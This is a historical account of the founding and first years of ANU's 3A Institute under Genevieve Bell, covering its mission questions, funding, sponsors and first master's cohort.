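# The founding of the 3A Institute at the Australian National University, 2017 to 2021

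## How Genevieve Bell came from Intel to the Australian National University

The 3A Institute was a research and teaching unit of the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. ANU launched it in September 2017 to build a new applied science for managing systems that run on artificial intelligence. Its founding partner was the data research arm of Australia's national science agency. The three As stood for autonomy, agency and assurance, which meant roughly whether a machine should operate by itself, how much it may decide without a person, and how anyone can show that it is safe. The institute's founder and director, Genevieve Bell, had trained as an anthropologist and came to Canberra after some eighteen years at the American chipmaker Intel.

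The university Bell joined had come late to engineering. Australia's federal Parliament passed the bill establishing ANU in August 1946, but according to the chronology in ANU's *Australia's national university*, the first computer science courses began in 1971, in the statistics department, and the first professor of engineering arrived in 1981. ANU had no undergraduate engineering degree until 1990. It built that degree around what it called systems engineering, an approach it describes as unique in Australia for its breadth, so ANU already had a precedent for the idea that engineers should look beyond their own specialty. By 2017, engineering and computing shared one of the university's seven colleges, the College of Engineering and Computer Science, whose dean was Elanor Huntington.

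The founding partner, Data61, was younger still. It was the digital and data arm of CSIRO (the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation), Australia's national science agency, and was formed by merging the research centre NICTA with CSIRO's own Digital Productivity group. In its review of the year to June 2017, which it counted as its first official year, Data61 listed 27 partner universities and 329 doctoral students on scholarships. According to its *Science Vision*, Data61 did research for particular industries and for the rest of CSIRO, alongside fundamental work on the science of data. Its four research programs covered machine learning, software, decision science and cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and acts on the physical world, as in a self-driving car. None of the four was an obvious fit for an anthropologist, which may be one reason Data61 shared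 an anthropologist with a university.

### An anthropologist at a chipmaker

Bell told Computerworld New Zealand, in *What is it going to feel like when technology is making decisions*, that her move into industry began in a Silicon Valley bar. A man asked what she did, and she said that she was an anthropologist and studied people. She had not given him her number, so he rang Bay Area anthropology departments asking for a red-headed Australian until the operator at Stanford University, where she was teaching, gave it to him. Lunch and introductions followed. She joined Intel in 1998, the year she finished her doctorate at Stanford.

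Intel, which made processors, had a practical reason to hire Bell. In *On Culture and Interaction Design*, an interview with Miller (2011), she traced the company's hiring of social scientists to the 1990s, when its traditional markets "changed and grew beyond recognition". Her work was ethnography, which meant going to where people live and watching what they do with the things they own. Miller remembered hearing her speak, a year or so after she joined, about her team's studies of homes in China. The team's results went back to Intel to inform the design of its products.

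Bell gave Willamette Week, a Portland newspaper, an example of the findings from such work. When smart objects knew things about consumers and passed them on, consumers would say that the device seemed "to be gossiping about me". An engineer would call this data sharing, but the people in the study were describing a breach of confidence, which would have been hard to learn from the device's specification. The example is an anecdote without numbers, but it concerns privacy and trust in connected machines, which later came under the institute's heading of assurance.

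Bell started Intel's first User Experience Group in 2005, within the division that made products for the home. User experience means how a product feels to use and how it fits into a person's life. Intel named her a Fellow, a senior technical rank, in 2008. She returned to the research laboratories in 2010 to direct a larger user experience group, whose subjects included big data and smart transport, and became a vice president in 2014. Late in her time at Intel, she ran a team of social scientists, interaction designers, human factors engineers and computer scientists in the Corporate Strategy Office, according to Open to Debate's *Genevieve Bell*. She was also the first woman to become a senior fellow at the company.

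Bell had also worked outside Intel before ANU hired her. From 2008 to 2010 she advised the government of South Australia as a Thinker in Residence, doing fieldwork on why people did or did not take up broadband. In 2011 she and the computer scientist Paul Dourish published *Divining a Digital Future*, an academic book on the culture of computing in everyday objects.

In an interview reprinted as ANU School of Cybernetics' *The New Cybernetics* (2022), Bell explained why this background mattered to the plan for the institute. She argued that once AI is inside lifts, trains, the electrical grid or people's bodies, researchers have to study the whole system, which computer scientists and electrical engineers cannot do alone. Years of listening to people in Silicon Valley describe the future had also left her wanting a "more contested, messy" version of it. Her example was an app that picks a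 sweater to match a pair of trousers. Its designers take for granted fast fashion, credit cards, just-in-time supply chains and a trail of personal data, and she wanted students to ask whether they want to support such a world. She also argued that because data always records what has already happened, a model of the future built from it will tend to be conservative.

Bell said all this in 2022, after the institute had taken shape, and hindsight may have made her account neater. Her career still supports much of her argument. She had run teams in which social scientists and engineers worked on the same products, and she was senior enough for engineers to take the results seriously. Moving from there to a university discipline was nevertheless a large step. Improving products can justify an Intel research group, but a new applied science needs methods that other people can learn and use without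 Bell's help, and her time at Intel could not show whether such methods existed.

### What Schmidt wanted

Brian Schmidt, an astronomer and a winner of the 2011 Nobel Prize in Physics, became ANU's vice-chancellor, its chief executive, in 2016 and launched a new strategic plan the following year. In ANU's *Annual Report 2017* he wrote about closer ties with business, government and bodies such as CSIRO. He also wrote about appointments in areas that society would need, including AI, cyber security, energy and space, and singled out Bell's.

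On 8 August 2017 Schmidt announced a 10-year plan to expand engineering and computer science, with Bell leading part of the expansion. Research Professional News reported that the plan covered courses and facilities. It also reported that Schmidt linked the plan to "the rising power of technology" and wanted more gender diversity among students and staff. In OpenGov Asia's *ANU announces 10-year plan to develop Artificial Intelligence capabilities*, Schmidt justified giving an anthropologist that job by arguing that the problems were "also about anthropology, sociology, psychology, economics, philosophy, public policy", and that only a combination of disciplines would produce the best answers.

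ANU hired Bell first, announced the expansion of engineering and computer science about six months later, and only then began working out what the expansion would contain. In October 2017 it was still advertising for a senior academic to spend six to twelve months helping to "develop a blueprint and business plan" for the college's next ten years. Higher Education Whisperer's *Re-imagining Computing at the Australian National University* (2017) reproduced the advertisement. In a later annual address, which Campus Morning Mail's *Schmidt sets out ANU objectives* covered, Schmidt still listed the "substantial expansion and re-imagination" of engineering and computer science among his ambitions for the coming year. This sequence gave Bell unusual freedom, and it meant that the 3A Institute began before the college had a settled design.

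Bell's job came with two titles, one of them a fellowship under the Vice-Chancellor's Entrepreneurial Fellows scheme. She was the first of its five appointments. In a blog post quoted by ANU Emeritus Faculty (2017), Schmidt called the scheme a "key element" in ANU's mission of developing new capabilities for the nation. He evidently wanted researchers whose work could be used outside the university. Bell came from industry, and the second fellow, Mark Kendall, had invented a patch for delivering vaccines. Another fellow was the plant scientist Owen Atkin, and ANU's *Owen Atkin announced 2019 Entrepreneurial Fellow* describes his efforts to bring the university together with agricultural technology companies.

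Bell was also the first holder of the Florence Violet McKenzie Chair, which honours Australia's first female electrical engineer, a lifelong advocate of technical education for women. ANU's *Establishing a new intellectual agenda* connects the chair with the inclusive use of technology and with an ambition to redefine the professions of "engineer", "technologist" and "computing professional". That fitted Schmidt's aim of bringing more women into the college, and Huntington praised Bell at her appointment as a leading figure in diversity and inclusion.

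### The call, and the other caller

Bell described her recruitment in a 2022 interview with Jim Euchner, the editor of the journal *Research-Technology Management*. She said Schmidt had decided to go "beyond the traditional science-based curriculum" and train engineers who also paid attention to the human side of their work, so he rang her and told her, "It is time to come home." She was living in Silicon Valley and did not want to leave. Further conversations changed her mind because, she said, she is most motivated by "being given a problem so big it seems insurmountable". The Hare Report's *Inside cybernetics, ANU-style*, an article sharply critical of what she went on to build, quotes this passage from the interview.

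Home was meant fairly literally. Bell had gone to school in Canberra, and her mother had taught at ANU, as The Canberra Times noted.

When Bell was appointed, Riley reported in *Expat Genevieve returns to Aust* that ANU and Data61 had approached her together with a "combined proposition". She would hold a professorship in Huntington's college and spend time on joint research at Data61's Canberra site. Data61's chief executive, Adrian Turner, spoke of wanting the best data science organisation in the region, and of questions about fairness when governments rely on algorithms. Bell's own account leaves out Data61, but the two accounts are compatible, since Schmidt may well have made the call with Data61's offer already in place. Data61's early involvement helps to explain why it was a co-founder when the institute opened.

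Turner also said that ANU had asked Bell to explore how data science, design thinking (a method of developing products by studying their users and testing prototypes) and ethnography could together change engineering, and that with Data61 she would consider what it means to be human in a data-driven economy. Riley's report doesn't mention an institute or use the term "artificial intelligence". Both had appeared by the time ANU publicised its expansion plan. By 2022 Bell was describing the challenge as "combining engineering with design thinking and ethics", with ethics in place of ethnography.

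The Canberra Times has Bell leaving Silicon Valley for Canberra in January 2017, while ANU and the World Economic Forum's biography, *Genevieve Bell*, give February as the month she joined the university. Most likely she moved in January and started work in February. The date of her promotion to senior fellow at Intel is harder to establish. It is usually given as 2016, but Computerworld Australia put it in February 2017, the month she started at ANU. Because she was not leaving Intel altogether, a promotion that month is less odd than it would otherwise be.

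### The Intel role she kept

Bell kept her ties with Intel. She wrote on Twitter that she would keep her title of senior fellow, according to iTnews' *ANU poaches Intel's Dr Genevieve Bell* (2017), and Riley also reported that she would keep her position. The World Economic Forum's biography, written while she was running the institute, lists her as a current vice president and senior fellow of Intel. The contributor notes to the 2022 interview and IPAA ACT's *Professor Genevieve Bell AO*, which dates from after she became vice-chancellor in January 2024, do the same. But the Canberra Times called her a former Intel vice-president in its report on the new institute, as did Times Higher Education's *Ex-Intel vice-president to lead Australian National University* some years later.

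In December 2024, the *Australian Financial Review* reported that Bell had kept a paid role at Intel after joining ANU in 2017 and had continued in it as vice-chancellor. According to Bushnell's (2024) summary in *Union calls on ANU Vice-Chancellor to go after second job revealed*, the role had ended on 15 November. The National Tertiary Education Union called on Bell to resign, and on the university's council to dismiss her if she did not. The union objected to a vice-chancellor having a second job, amid a wider dispute that year over her management of the university. An ANU spokesperson replied that the reporting drew on the university's own website, that the council had known of the arrangement, and that academics commonly work with outside organisations in their fields.

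On 10 January 2025, ANU's chancellor and pro-chancellor, Bishop and Kitchen (2025), gave a fuller defence in *Statement from Chancellor and Pro-Chancellor on Vice-Chancellor Bell's former role with Intel*. They wrote that the role was "well known and celebrated", and that Bell had disclosed it and received approval under every relevant policy since 2017, including the university's 52-day rule on paid outside work and its policy on disclosing interests. She had also made declarations to the council from 2021.

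The two sides largely agree on the facts, including that the role existed and ended in November 2024. They disagree over whether a vice-chancellor should have held it. For the institute's founding years, the concern is that the director of a body set up to study the safe management of AI was also paid by a company that sells computer chips. Disclosure rules exist for such ties, and if Bishop and Kitchen are right, ANU knew about this one and approved it from the start. However, they were speaking for the university in defence of its own decision. The union's complaint, as Bushnell reported it, did not suggest that Intel had influenced the institute's work. Bishop and Kitchen described both the role and the pay as limited, but did not give the sum or the number of days.

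## The launch in September 2017 and the institute's mission

Schmidt recalled in a blog post, quoted by ANU Emeritus Faculty, that ANU announced the 3A Institute on the night Bell gave a lecture about her vision for technology at the university. The ANU College of Systems and Society, the successor to Huntington's college, dates the founding to 2 September 2017, while other accounts give 4 September. The later date looks more likely for the announcement, because 2 September was a Saturday and Startup Daily's *Australian National University partners with CSIRO's Data61 to tackle AI regulations* (2017) reported the news on 5 September.

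The institute was part of Schmidt's 10-year plan, and the people who spoke for it wanted different things. Schmidt wanted research and policy responses that would prepare Australia for "the big social, cultural and political questions" about technology. Turner, Data61's chief executive, told OpenGov Asia that Australia had a chance to "seed new industries of global relevance" as computing, biology and advanced materials converged. Arthur Sinodinos, the federal Minister for Industry, Innovation and Science, expected the institute to "build technical capability" and to work out what AI would mean for everyone, according to Innovators Magazine's *Aussie institute investigates AI*. Information Age reported that he also thought science alone could not solve the problems AI would bring. Bell said people felt "simultaneously terrified, optimistic and ultimately ambivalent".

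Bell told The Canberra Times that, "as bolshie as it sounds", she wanted to build a new applied science within five years, a goal that none of these statements mentions. She described computer science and engineering as "two ways in" but saw room for another, which would take AI, big data, semi-autonomous machines and networked everyday objects together. This was a much harder task than setting up a competent research centre, which would probably have satisfied Schmidt, Turner and Sinodinos.

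Data61's role as co-founder is unclear. Turner said in a statement printed in Technology Decisions' *Institute part of ANU's 10-year tech plan* that it was "contributing talent and resources" as founding partner, but he did not say how much money or how many staff. The institute was part of an ANU college and was led by an ANU professor. The ANU School of Cybernetics describes it as the first of the university's innovation institutes, which were units alongside the ordinary schools for trying out new kinds of teaching and applied research. ANU therefore seems to have run the institute with Data61's support. The partnership outlasted the launch, and in December 2018 Bell still named Data61 as founding partner in iTnews' *Microsoft, Macquarie Group and KPMG throw weight behind AI institute*. She argued there that every applied science of the past 150 years had come from universities, industry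 and government working together. If she was right, a national science agency was worth having as a partner even if it contributed little money.

### The case for a new discipline

Bell set out her argument at length in late 2017 at Web Directions, a technology conference in Sydney. According to the transcript in Conffab's *Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidt had suggested reimagining engineering, and Bell had replied that they should build something new.

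She began with a World Economic Forum chart that divides the past 250 years into four waves of industrialisation, the latest driven by cyber-physical systems. The chart troubled her because there was "not a human in sight". She concluded that people had responded to each wave by creating a discipline.

Steam engines led to trains, then railways and whole transport systems. People who were good at thinking about "steel under pressure" were the wrong people to manage these systems, and engineers took on the work. Bell traced their training to the École Polytechnique, which opened in Paris in 1794. Mass production then brought capital together on a new scale. In 1881 a Philadelphia industrialist offered the University of Pennsylvania $100,000 for a better bookkeeper. The university's president instead proposed a new way of thinking about business, which led to the Wharton School. By the 1960s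 the American government was the world's largest buyer of computing power and worried about depending on programming languages owned by the manufacturers. It approached George Forsythe, a mathematician at Stanford, who completed a computer science curriculum with about 30 others in December 1968. According to Bell, academics took the curriculum home and started departments to teach it.

Each time, Bell argued, separate machines had grown into a system, and managing the system took different skills from building the machines. She said algorithms, machine learning and connected devices were now "rapidly becoming a system" too. The world would still need computer scientists, but it would also need people in a new field, and she admitted that she did not know what to call it.

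Engineering is the weakest of her three precedents. The École Polytechnique opened ten years before a steam locomotive first ran on rails, so the railways cannot have prompted it. Bell gave a political reason for the school. France had killed its king and pushed its priests aside, she said, and the new regime wanted science to supply the authority they had lost. Computer science fits much better, but Forsythe was codifying work that Stanford and others had already begun, while Bell proposed to write a curriculum and use it to train the first practitioners. She also noted that engineering took about 50 years to get its name, far longer than a five-year plan allows.

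Her timetable allowed two years for reviewing the literature and making sense of the field, and three more, to 2022, for getting a curriculum "out to the planet". ANU's statement of the institute's aims lists what should exist by the end: a set of critical questions, an intellectual framework drawing on several disciplines, new certifications, a first cohort of scholars and "a first wave of certified practitioners". The aims did not specify how many practitioners there should be or who would certify them, so the institute could largely decide for itself whether it had succeeded.

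The wider public heard Bell's case in October 2017, when she gave the Boyer Lectures, an annual Australian Broadcasting Corporation series on national questions that began in 1959. In the four *Boyer Lectures* (2017), she examined what it means to be human, and Australian, in a digital world. In the live lecture, *Fast, smart and connected* (2017), recorded in Sydney on 21 October, she asked how to build a world "that is not about our worst impulses, but our best".

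In a Guardian article the same month, which Rise Up Times reposted, Bell made the case in more political terms than in her conference talk. She wrote that Australia needed new practitioners to manage the digital world and others to regulate it, and that "just tweaking existing disciplines" would not produce them. She asked whether the country should test algorithms before release, as it tests drugs, and suggested certifying regulators and politicians in technology, much as company directors have to show that they understand finance. She also called for hard public conversations about the ethics of new technologies. Bell, who had been directing the 3A Institute for seven weeks, was "not sure" whether these required an institute, a consortium or a government think tank. Presumably she had in mind a forum for public debate, separate from the work of founding a discipline.

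### Autonomy, agency and assurance

The institute organised its work around three sets of questions, which the ANU School of Cybernetics still publishes.

Autonomy raises the questions of whether engineers should make a system operate by itself even if they can, how an autonomous system differs from an automated one, and what people might lose by handing a human process over to it. Bell told the Web Directions audience that Western philosophers had argued about autonomy for 2,000 years, and that some cultures do not think in terms of separate, self-directed actors. An engineer who treats autonomy as a technical setting is therefore taking a position on a disputed idea.

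On agency, the institute asked how much a system may decide without a person. It also asked whether a system that learns may change its own behaviour, whether it then bears any responsibility for what it does, and who can override it. Bell compared this with how the law treats people under 18, who act for themselves in many ways but may not vote or buy alcohol.

Assurance covers how to establish that a system is safe and lawful, and how to convince the people who have to live with it. Bell put risk, indemnity, privacy and trust under this heading. Countries had never agreed on a world standard for electricity, and she expected none for AI, so systems approved in one place would keep being introduced in others with different rules.

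A self-driving car shows how the three fit together. Making it brake at the right moment is a technical problem. Whether it should drive itself on an unlit country road is a question of autonomy, and the answer may differ for a city street. If an animal leaps out in front of it, agency covers whether the car may swerve across the centre line on its own, whether it may brake differently next time because of what it has learned, and whether the passenger, the manufacturer or the police can override it.

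Bell illustrated assurance with a story about Volvo's trials in Australia. In her account, the designers had modelled roadside hazards on caribou, which worked well enough for cows, dogs and deer, but kangaroos move on two legs and the car ran into them. An Australian regulator would want to know what animals the manufacturer had tested the car on, whether local law covered the case and who would pay for a crash. After hearing the answers, the regulator might well return to the first question and keep the car off country roads after dark.

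### Three more questions and a new name

By October 2020, when Bell gave the TED talk *6 big ethical questions about the future of AI*, the three questions had become six. The new ones were about interfaces, indicators and intent.

Bell often explained such ideas using the smart lifts in office towers, as in her podcast interview *Artificial Intelligence*. Passengers choose a floor before they get in, and there are no buttons inside. The lift has tracked how people use the building and may already be waiting for those who go out for coffee at 11:30. Most passengers don't know they are using a simple form of AI, and one of the institute's questions about interfaces was how people would know. Indicators are the measures of a system's success. Lift companies would naturally measure waiting times, but Bell regarded productivity and efficiency as "values we've imposed on our systems", and the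 institute also wanted measures of safety, sustainability and responsibility. Intent concerns why the system exists, whom it serves and who holds power over whom. A landlord might buy the same lift to save electricity or to record everyone's movements.

The School of Cybernetics calls intent the last set of questions "but in some ways the first". Intent fills a gap in the founding questions, which are mostly about a machine that somebody has already decided to build and less about who wanted it and why.

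The name of the discipline also changed, from an applied science to a branch of engineering. *Autonomy, Agency and Assurance Innovation Institute (3A Institute)*, the institute's member entry on the website of Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profits, still describes it as creating a "new applied science", specifically for managing cyber-physical systems. Bell was still talking about applied sciences in December 2018, but by June 2020 the institute's writers preferred "a new branch of engineering". Bell's official biography changed in the same way. The version on the website of the podcast Seriously Social gives her mission as "building a new applied science", while ANU School of Cybernetics' *Distinguished Professor Genevieve Bell* has "building a new branch of engineering" in nearly the same sentence. ANU's later histories use the newer phrase even for 2017, which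 makes the original plan look more settled than it was.

The change amounts to a partial retreat. In 2017 Bell had wanted a field that would stand beside engineering, as computer science does. Calling it a branch of engineering was a smaller claim and easier to defend inside an engineering college. It also suited the plan to certify practitioners, since engineering already had ways of licensing its members.

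### Were the questions new?

The blogger behind Higher Education Whisperer, who taught professional ethics and heard Bell lecture around the time of the launch, doubted the whole scheme and went through Bell's three questions in turn. On autonomy, the blogger wrote that machines had acted on their own for decades and that autonomous weapons had existed for more than a century. Agency "seems to be the same question as the first". On assurance, the blogger argued that engineers had always had to consider how safe a thing should be and how to find out whether it was. The blogger granted that AI made this harder, but said it was already a routine question for students of professional ethics.

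Bell had somewhat invited the complaint about agency by introducing it at Web Directions as the limits on an object's autonomy. The institute's published questions separate the two better. A smart lift has plenty of autonomy because it runs all day without an operator, but it can decide only which car goes to which floor. It would have much more agency if its owner let it choose whom to carry. The blogger's own example supports the institute's distinction. The Commonwealth Bank was then facing accusations over some 54,000 cases of money laundering in which automated teller machines had handled the cash. Nobody disputed that the machines worked by themselves. The blogger wanted to know who was responsible, and the institute put responsibility under agency. Some overlap remains, since the autonomy questions also cover degrees of autonomy.

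The point about assurance is harder to answer. The institute could reply that its systems are used in countries their designers never considered, take in new data there and may change their behaviour after someone has approved them, whereas an engineer who signs off a bridge can expect it to be unchanged a year later. This difference makes the old question more difficult, as the blogger had already allowed, but it does not make the question new.

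Bell gave a stronger reply in a 2020 interview with two podcasters, Royal-Lawson and Axbom, in *Digital anthropology*. Before the railways, English towns set their clocks by the local sun, and a difference of a few minutes did no harm. Once several trains shared a track, such a difference could kill people. The railway companies therefore created their own time, and around 1880 Parliament made it the standard for everyone. Bell doubted that George Stephenson, who built the locomotives, could have foreseen that he was changing time, and she did not think he should have had to, but she said that "someone in that system surely might have".

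The institute wanted to train such a person, and the story makes a good case that the job needs doing. It doesn't settle whether the job needs its own discipline. Engineering schools could teach their students to take a broader view, as ANU's systems engineering degree had tried to do since 1990. Katherine Daniell, a professor at the institute, argued in her essay *Building a new branch of engineering* (2020) that no single existing discipline could produce the new one. She compared disciplines working side by side to a salad, and closer cooperation to a soup in which some ingredients are still recognisable. The institute wanted a cake, whose ingredients can't be separated again. She conceded that its own teachers were still at the salad or soup stage, and that the result might turn out to be "just another turn of system science". She expected the students to combine the disciplines, because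 the institute had no finished design for the new one and meant to create it through teaching.

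## First staff, sponsors and master's students, 2018 and 2019

The institute first planned to spend three years on intensive case studies before opening a master's degree, but at the beginning of 2018 Bell reversed the order. According to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *How do you teach a new branch of engineering into existence?* (2020), she challenged her small team to go beyond theorising about a more responsible future for AI and start bringing it about through education.

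She thought the original plan was too slow. She expected the world to have changed significantly by 2021, when the case studies would end, and she wanted organisations to have people who understood and could practise responsible AI well before then. Her staff wrote in mid-2020 that she seemed to have been right, but by then the pandemic had changed the world in ways that had little to do with her argument about AI.

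Case studies could have shown the institute what people who run cyber-physical systems need to know. Without them, staff had to base the syllabus largely on their own judgement. But starting with teaching brought in the first students about two years sooner, and staff could see what people from different fields managed to learn together, which no case study could have shown them. Staff also went on studying new systems with outside partners, and industry cases became part of the teaching.

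The Higher Education Whisperer blogger, who had doubted the scheme in 2017, attended the opening in February 2019 and was still doubtful. In *New Applied Science of Cyber-physical Systems* (2019), the blogger wrote that inventing a discipline while teaching it is "rarely attempted, and even more rarely succeeds", and suggested that the students research earlier attempts. One was at Griffith University in Queensland, where the first chairman of environmental studies, Calvin Rose, had to work out in the early 1970s what the field consisted of. Another was the Bauhaus, the German art and design school, which suffered from internal conflict and outside pressure. Griffith's environmental studies survived, which shows that a discipline can be invented this way, though one success is little evidence of how likely that is.

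### The people who designed the degree

Katherine Daniell and Amy McLennan designed the master's degree, according to the General Sir John Monash Foundation's *John Monash Scholars design a world-first graduate program*. Both had held the foundation's scholarships, which pay for Australians to do postgraduate study abroad. Daniell used hers for a doctorate at AgroParisTech in France, where she studied engineering management and French work on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. She became the institute's research lead and convened the degree. McLennan, a medical anthropologist, was a research fellow.

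Daniell seems to have come from ANU's Fenner School of Environment and Society. The university's *Annual Report 2018* (2019) lists her there and names her as one of 15 researchers who shared about A$6.1 million in start-up grants that year.

Ellen Broad, a data policy specialist, was a senior fellow by mid-2020, when she, Daniell and Caitlin Bentley, by then an honorary research fellow, wrote up the teaching experiment. Ehsan Nabavi was a research fellow by September 2019, and *Nature* had profiled him in an article that Bell cited as a record of how the team combined disciplines. Alexandra Zafiroglu and Andrew Meares joined in the year to September 2019. Zafiroglu, an anthropologist who had worked at Intel, as Bell had, came as a professor. Meares had been a press photographer.

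The institute's staff included a photographer and several anthropologists, which is unusual for an engineering college. The institute mixed professions because it believed AI systems cross industries and societies, so no one profession sees the whole of any system. Bell gave a more technical reason in Microsoft's *3A Institute charts path to responsible ethical AI at scale*. She asked people to imagine drones, autonomous vehicles and smart electrical grids as "manifestations of the same technical system". If she was right, specialists in grids and cars were working on the same problem without knowing it, and both could learn from a course that brought them together.

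The staff still left most of the combining to the students, whom Daniell called the catalyst for a "collective brain". She published this hopeful theory before the class had graduated. Her colleagues admitted that working across professions and cultures also occasionally led to "the most painful arguments".

### Who paid

From the start, ANU expected the institute to find outside money. The university's executive approved the rules for innovation institutes in September 2017, the month of the launch. According to ANU's annual report for that year, each institute would have its own funding model, including external funding, and "must be financially sustainable". The unusual structure was meant to appeal to more kinds of funder than an ordinary school could. The vice-chancellor would decide which institutes to set up, and ANU expected three or four by 2021.

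It is not clear how much ANU itself contributed. The same report lists the founding of the 3A Institute in its chapter on the National Institutes Grant, the federal money that ANU receives for work of national significance. This suggests that some of the grant may have gone to the institute, but the passages on it give no sum. The report for 2018 records only that the institute exists, although it gives figures for neighbouring schemes, such as A$3.6 million for seven fellowships that help researchers turn their work into practical uses. It also records that WearOptimo, Mark Kendall's venture in wearable medical devices and by then a fellow innovation institute, had won A$890,000 from the federal government before it opened.

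Data61's share is just as hard to establish. In the 2017 report, Schmidt called the institute a "joint venture" between ANU and Data61, which suggests a larger commitment than "founding partner" does. But he did not say how the two had divided the costs.

The accounting and consulting firm KPMG, the financial group Macquarie and Microsoft joined as sponsors in December 2018. Their representatives gave iTnews general reasons. Macquarie's chief technology officer, Steve Brown, wanted to encourage students to think differently, and James Mabbott of KPMG called the project a "logical extension" of the firm's work on data and innovation. None of the three companies announced how much it would contribute.

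The companies helped pay for scholarships. The institute wanted to fund its whole first class because the degree was new, and it would have been hard to ask people to pay for a course staff were still writing. The sponsors also came to events, suggested ideas for students to explore and introduced staff and students to people in industry.

The institute wanted to train people to judge whether AI systems were safe and whom they served, but Microsoft, one of its sponsors, sells such systems. A student with a scholarship from three large companies might hesitate to conclude that one of their products should not exist. The institute could reply that its students needed to see real systems at work, which few organisations outside industry could show them. Suggesting ideas also gives sponsors much less control than choosing topics. Still, the accounts of the sponsors' behaviour come from the institute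 and Microsoft, both of which were unlikely to report a disagreement.

The only figure for the scholarships comes from Woroni, ANU's student newspaper, which reported that all 16 members of the first class received A$50,000 tax-free. That makes A$800,000 in total, excluding salaries, equipment and any tuition fees that ANU waived. The institute said that the three companies helped pay for the scholarships, but not how much they contributed.

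The A$50,000 figure is probably about right, but it comes from a disputed article. Woroni was relaying claims that an anonymous whistleblower had made to the *Australian Financial Review*, and ANU asked Woroni to retract the article. Woroni kept it, with amendments, and apologised for giving too little context on scholarships and other subjects. The figure stayed in the amended version, and it fits the institute's stated wish to fund the class fully.

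### Choosing sixteen students

Bell launched the degree in September 2018 at the Shine Dome, the Australian Academy of Science's building in Canberra. In *Reflecting on 2 years of the 3A Institute*, she recalled that the staff had no name for the new field yet and knew only that they had to begin. The institute advertised on social media and received 173 applications. Microsoft reported that they came from all over the world, from people with backgrounds "from astronomy to zoology". The institute accepted 16 applicants.

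The staff considered academic and professional records, but they also looked for people who were willing to work with others very different from themselves, take risks and put up with uncertainty. They chose the 16 students in several stages. The General Sir John Monash Foundation's *3A Institute launches Master of Applied Cybernetics program for 2021* describes how the institute selected the 2021 class as a group, to get a mix of backgrounds, experiences and demographics, and kept it below 20. If the first selection worked the same way, a strong applicant could have lost a place to someone whose experience the class lacked. That is a sensible way to choose students who are supposed to teach one another, although it makes rejections harder to explain.

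Olivia Reeves, one of those chosen, came from a public sector job. The Higher Education Whisperer blogger, who worked at ANU and had sat with the students in the computer science common room, described them in *3Ai Masters 2020 Program Open* (2019) as a "diverse and interesting collection of people". Some were "hard core computer nerds", the blogger added, though with a wide range of interests. The blogger still found the institute's purpose "a bit hard to explain".

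### What they studied

The class began in February 2019 with a course called Fundamentals of a New Applied Science I. The degree became the Master of Applied Cybernetics, two years before the institute adopted the word "cybernetics" in its own name. Until November the students spent their time in seminars, workshops and a laboratory. They learned to frame critical questions about cyber-physical systems, studied such systems through industry cases, and learned enough programming, hardware and networking to build their own.

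The ANU School of Cybernetics lists the principles behind this programme. Students should know the history of a technology, because its origins help explain why engineers design it as they do today. The teaching materials should come from a wide range of people. Students should also learn to ask the right question before they try to solve a problem, and to analyse a whole system as well as program its parts. With a smart lift, for example, a student would look into how lifts came to be automated and who wanted this one before turning to the code, whereas most engineering courses start closer to the code.

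The Australian Broadcasting Corporation covered one assignment, SenseBreast by the student Kathy Reid, in 2019. Bell singled it out in her review but did not describe it, so the review shows that the students' work could attract attention outside the university but gives little information about what they could build.

In early 2020, each student worked on a longer final project, or capstone, with a partner from industry or research. The capstones were the degree's closest thing to a test of the new approach, since each student had to apply it to a partner's problem without help from classmates. All 16 students graduated on 17 July 2020. By then they were spread across Australia and overseas, and ANU School of Cybernetics' *Graduation of the #3Aifirstcohort and Director, Genevieve Bell's commencement address* (2020) records that the institute held the ceremony online.

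### The class as an experiment

The institute treated the students as partners in its research as well as learners. They recorded their views of the degree in video diaries, surveys, review workshops and conversations with staff, who also added their own reflections. The institute used this feedback to change courses and teaching methods during the year, and planned to continue until four successive classes had contributed.

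Changing a course halfway through is awkward because its parts depend on one another. ANU School of Cybernetics' *3Ai's shortlisting in the AFR Higher Education Awards reinforces our commitment* (2020) describes how each adjustment to selection, teaching or the networks that students joined afterwards affected other parts of the programme. The staff were also surprised by how much students drew on their own experience and by the links they made between courses, which gives some support to Daniell's theory that the students would do the combining.

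The evidence would be stronger if the institute had published what it changed. In its accounts, the institute explains how staff collected feedback and says that they acted on it, but gives no example of a course that students found wanting and what replaced it. The institute had also chosen these 16 people partly because they could tolerate uncertainty, paid them to attend, and invited them to help design the degree, which made them an unusually favourable class to learn from. Staff could learn from them which parts of the course worked better than others, but not whether the degree would suit students who paid their own fees and expected a finished syllabus.

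While the master's degree was still running, the institute turned some of the degree's material into short courses and tried them out in large Australian firms. The first was called Thinking Beyond AI. Short courses could reach people who would never take a year off work for a master's. They were also a plausible source of income for the institute, which had to support itself and had funded its entire first class.

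### Bell's review after two years

In September 2019 Bell reviewed the institute's first two years in a celebratory piece for supporters, mostly about people and events. She wrote that the institute had found sponsors, its students had arrived, and its staff had spoken on "countless stages" around the world. The institute had also helped bring two events to Australia for the first time. It put on *Ada the Show* with its sponsors, and Hopper Down Under was held in Brisbane in July as an offshoot of the American Hopper celebration of women in computing.

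Bell also called the mission a new branch of engineering, and even used the phrase for the degree she had launched a year before. On 13 February 2019, a headline in ANU's *Research news* still described the first students as arriving "to define a new applied science". The institute seems to have changed its wording during the next seven months, while it was teaching its first class.

She was more cautious about the discipline itself. The staff had "started to articulate" its intellectual framework over the previous year, and a few pieces of it had appeared online. The curriculum was still changing, and the institute was recruiting its second class after another strong round of applications. It had given short courses to a handful of organisations and planned more.

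Progress toward the five-year goals of 2017 was uneven. The institute had its first students well ahead of its original plan and had begun work on the framework, but it had done little on certification. Under the launch plan, a first group of practitioners was to be certified by 2022, and Bell now wrote that the institute was "starting to work on" what professional standards in the field should look like. Nobody had yet settled what a practitioner would have to know, although the first 16 students were two months from finishing their coursework.

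## Doctoral students, research and the move into the School of Cybernetics, 2020 and 2021

The institute's second master's class began in early 2020. In May, the institute posted one of the class's homework exercises online every two weeks to give a sense of student life, according to a list of posts kept by the ANU School of Cybernetics. By then the pandemic was disrupting the whole university. The first class graduated online in July, and the college froze travel and cancelled conferences, workshops and retreats.

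After that graduation, the institute published a call for applications for the following year, ANU School of Cybernetics' *2021*. The 2021 class would be the third, and the last to take the degree while staff were still redesigning it, as they meant to settle the programme from 2022. In June they had planned to collect feedback from four classes, so either the experiment had been shortened by a year or they intended to keep studying the degree after settling its design. The staff wrote that the name for the kind of engineer they were training was "still forthcoming".

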